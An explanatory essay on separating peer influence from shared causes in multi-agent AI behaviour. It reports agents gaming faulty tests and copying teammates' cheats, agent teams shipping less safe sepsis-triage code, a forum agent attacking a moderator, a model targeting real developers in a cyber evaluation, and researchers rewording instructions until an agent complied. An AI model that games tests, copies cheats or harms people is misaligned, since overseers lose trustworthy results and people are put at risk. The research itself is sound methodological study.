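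More real logs exist for older models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 past evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour. The comparison will be harder for newer models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of evaluations as they run. These measures should prevent another such incident, but as a result there will probably be no comparable record of how the models whose improvement is in dispute behave with an open connection.

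## Separating the influence of other agents from shared causes

Before the forum agent published its attack, it had read two other agents' complaints about the same moderator. Those complaints may have given it the idea. But all three agents may run on the same model, have similar persona files, or have had posts removed by that moderator that afternoon. Any of these could make them behave alike even if they had never read one another's posts.

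A shared cause can produce a strong correlation between the behaviour of agents that don't influence each other. Suppose the moderator deletes posts heavily every other week. In those weeks each agent has a 40% chance of attacking, whatever the others do, and in quiet weeks nobody attacks. Each agent then attacks in 20% of all weeks, but in 40% of the weeks in which a particular peer attacks. To someone who didn't know about the deletions, an attack by one agent would appear to double the chance of an attack by another.

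### The same problem in human groups

Social scientists have long struggled to separate the influence of other agents from shared causes. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this the reflection problem because it resembles watching a person and a mirror image move together. Without some knowledge of optics, an observer could not tell from the movements alone whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

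*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) uses the example of teenagers leaving school. A pupil may be more likely to leave because many schoolmates do (an endogenous effect) or because of the schoolmates' social background (an exogenous effect). The 2006 lecture adds correlated effects, in which pupils behave alike because they are similar and face similar conditions.

When the members of a group are all alike, Manski's linear model reduces to

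m = a + βm, so m = a / (1 − β)

where m is the group's average rate of the behaviour, a is the rate each member would have without any influence from the group, and β is the strength of that influence. Suppose 40% of a group of agents cheat. They may each have a 40% tendency to cheat and ignore one another (β = 0), or a 20% tendency that the group doubles (β = 0.5), or a 10% tendency that it quadruples (β = 0.75). Observing more agents in the same group won't help to choose between these. Manski proves that β can be recovered only if the traits that affect behaviour vary within groups in suitable ways. Copies of one model with one prompt have no such variation, so they are a worse case than most human groups.

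Knowing who is connected to whom might seem to help, but Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that it generally does not. Their example is two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may also have become friends because both like roller coasters, which appeal to the same thrill-seeking temperament that makes people jump off bridges. Or the bridge may be collapsing. The tendency of similar individuals to form ties is called homophily, and it creates a statistical link in three steps:

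1. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of Joey's temperament.
2. Because they are friends, Joey's temperament is evidence of Ian's.
3. Ian's temperament affects what Ian does next.

Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence. Matching people on known traits doesn't solve the problem if an unmeasured trait affects both their friendships and their behaviour.

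Agents can also influence which other agents they encounter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where undesired behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. Those that read it may therefore have already been more inclined to cheat than other agents, which makes it hard to judge how much the board influenced them.

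### What is different about copies of a model

Copies of a model are easier to investigate than people in some ways. Shalizi and Thomas show that influence can be measured if the researcher observes either the traits that drive behaviour or those that drive the choice of friends. An operator knows an agent's model and prompt, which account for much of its temperament. Manski proves that a researcher who doesn't already know people's reference groups can't work them out from behaviour, but an operator can see in the transcripts which peers' posts an agent read. An outsider looking at Moltbook doesn't have the transcripts or know each agent's model and prompt.

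Most importantly, an operator can run the experiment that would be unethical with Ian and Joey, and can repeat it hundreds of times. There are four main ways to do this.

The investigator decides at random which copies of the forum agent see the two complaints. Before exposure, those copies differ from the others only by chance, so neither homophily nor a shared grievance can explain a difference in attack rates.

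As with lines in a persona file, replacing the complaints is safer than deleting them. The replacements could be posts about software from the same two peers. Another version can keep the complaints but present them as the agent's own notes, to test whether it matters that a peer wrote them.

Connecting the agent to randomly chosen peers instead of its current ones removes the effect of the agent choosing its own peers. However, agents in the same network affect one another, so an investigator comparing two ways of connecting them has to treat each network, rather than each agent, as one observation.

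Testing agents that run on different models can help separate the influence of other agents from the effect of shared weights. If these agents behave alike only when they can read one another's posts, shared weights are an unlikely explanation. Copies of one model may also do the same thing in isolation, which shows that the behaviour can occur without influence from other copies.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating

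*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. That total includes each agent once for every round it took part in, and 16,129 of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most of these experiments, the record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise, so correct code was always marked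 as rejected.

Vaid controlled the exposure in some comparisons but not in others.

| Comparison | Share that cheated | Who determined the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat in a live team's record, or only honest work | 94% v 4% | The teammates, by cheating or not |
| One accepted cheat in the record, or none (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 96% v 44% | Vaid |
| The same (GPT-4.1) | 86% v 9% | Vaid |
| Acceptance left in place, or reversed after an audit | 96% v 68% | Vaid |
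| At least one cheating neighbour in a network, or none | 44% v 2% | Mostly the neighbours, by cheating or not |
| Honest agents in a network silent, or posting warnings | 30% v 12% | Vaid |

The 94% figure seems to come from the second experiment, in which teams of 4 or 16 worked for three rounds and nobody planted a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, so if it tempted agents to cheat, they could leave an early cheat in the record and also cheat more later for the same reason. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. If a third of the problems tempted every agent and the rest tempted none, the later figures would be close to 94% and 4% even if agents did not influence each other.

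The planted records rule out that explanation. Vaid gave every condition the same problems and chose how many accepted cheats the record contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised Luna's rate by 52 percentage points. This is strong evidence of influence, although the effect is much smaller than the 90-point gap in the live teams.

Vaid also found that an apparent effect of teamwork came from a shared cause, a sentence in the team's prompt. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, compared with 33% in the first round of the team experiment, but the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated.

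### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The record had no labels. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

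Vaid chose the planted agents, the connections and whether the honest agents posted warnings. But after the first round, whether an agent had a cheating neighbour depended mainly on the neighbours' own behaviour. Neighbours shared a model, a prompt and a problem, and had often seen the same code. The gap between 44% and 2% therefore includes any effect of these shared causes.

The first round shows that copying was not the only cause. The 11% is a share of 764 agents, or about 84 that cheated. With 191 unplanted agents in each network, 764 agents would fill four networks, and each planted cheater had six neighbours. At most 24 of the 84 could have been copying a planted cheat. (The overall rate of 2% for agents without a cheating neighbour is lower than this implies, probably because it also covers other rounds and networks.)

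Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any neighbour did, and ran another experiment to find out why. Being in a large team made almost no difference, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. But 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates' code fail the test, so these agents were responding to their peers without imitating them.

Cheating also depended on the problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although these networks also contained a planted cheater. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly rearranged links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, but there were too few networks to conclude much about the effect of the connections.

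### What the agents took from their teammates

A teammate's accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and signals that cheating is permitted. Vaid's experiments suggest that both matter. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating without showing any method. Most agents also copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected, which suggests that the method was useful to them without permission. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

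All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Much of what looks like social influence here may therefore be the effect of putting a working solution in the prompt, whatever its stated source. The choice of planted text also matters. In one comparison, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters, so an investigator who invents a peer's message may underestimate the influence of a real one.

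Seeing an accepted cheat had much less effect once the earlier conversation was removed. Agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Other agents could also discourage cheating. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a separate experiment, 82% cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

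All the OpenAI models and both small open models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The same exposure can therefore have a large effect on one model and none on another, an interaction of the kind described earlier. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, as Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents on a forum would copy an attack on a moderator.

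### When working in a team changes behaviour

Other agents can also affect an agent's behaviour without providing an example to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not both catch nearly all cases and meet the cost target, so they had to compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program caught. With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. They scored about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about five points lower with the two less capable models.

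Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data (T), discovered that it was missing sepsis patients (D) and tried to fix it (F). They then fitted

safety score = model + set-up + t·T + d·D + f·F

to 1,054 runs. Without the last three terms, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. With them, the difference fell to 0.039. The three behaviours thus accounted for (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241, or 84%, of the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, they accounted for only 16%, and that reduction was not quite statistically significant.

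Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the set-ups at random, so the gap between teams and single agents is a causal effect. They acknowledge that the 84% is not a causal effect, because they observed whether agents tested, discovered and fixed problems rather than assigning those behaviours at random. Something else, such as how much attention an agent paid to patients from the start, could have led to both more testing and a better program. The formula also associates discovering harm with a lower score, presumably because a worse program gives agents more harm to discover.

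The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, but a low score could still have influenced what it looked for. Repeating the analysis without giving it the scores would test this.

The experiments with different team structures provide better evidence. Appointing one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 0.264, slightly more than the original gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this difference, because the second instruction also mentions safety but still lets each coder rely on the others. The explanation is much less convincing for the recommender task, where appointing a safety lead raised the score by only 0.015.

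### Live agents with owners and strangers

Experiments like these leave out much of what happens around deployed agents. In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, agents had owners with administrative control, but other people could message them by email or on Discord. The four Kimi K2.5 agents were on one Discord server and the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents were on another, so shared weights could explain any similarity between agents on the same server.

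In one episode, two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling two agents to reply to each other, and the exchange lasted about an hour. Agents can therefore keep each other going, although the first exchange had depended on a person.

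There is a better case for influence between Mira, the agent mentioned earlier that announced a new policy, and another agent called Doug. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although they had the same model and owner. After they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request was part of a manipulation attempt, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. The order of events and Mira's direct reference to Doug's warning make influence plausible. But Mira never saved the new policy, and nobody repeated the request with and without the warning to see whether Mira's behaviour had changed.

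Doug and Mira also agreed when a researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both rejected the claim and treated their agreement as extra confirmation. But both had relied on the Discord account that was supposedly compromised, and two copies of a model that make the same mistake from the same evidence aren't independent checks.

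These cases can't be used to divide responsibility among model, peers and people, because each is a single sequence of events with no comparison run. The cases are also unevenly selected, because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. In the planted "constitution" case, the agent initially refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. How often it complied therefore depended partly on the researcher's persistence.

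### How little agents on Moltbook replied to one another

Moltbook had far more agents, and they seemed to develop religions, governments and economies together within days. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. Of the 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. Most comments (88.8%) responded directly to a post, and no conversation went more than four replies deep.

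There was also evidence of shared causes. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as similar names or duplicate posts, which would fit several accounts having one owner. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names. About half of all comments were copies of a template, according to a conference poster by Zhang and colleagues. Counting such accounts as separate agents that had caught an idea from one another would greatly exaggerate the amount of influence. (The timing of posts, discussed earlier, is a separate and weaker kind of evidence about who was in control.)

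These figures are a good reason not to assume that a theme spread through conversation, but they don't rule out influence between agents. If each reply had gone to a random agent, only about 0.02% of the pairs would have been reciprocal, so 4.1% is low for a community but well above chance. An agent can also read a post and imitate it without replying, as Vaid's agents did with their teammates' code. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agents on the site shifted their content towards whatever received upvotes, which would not show up as reciprocal replies. An experimenter could test the effect of votes by showing copies of one agent the same posts with randomly assigned scores and comparing what they write next.
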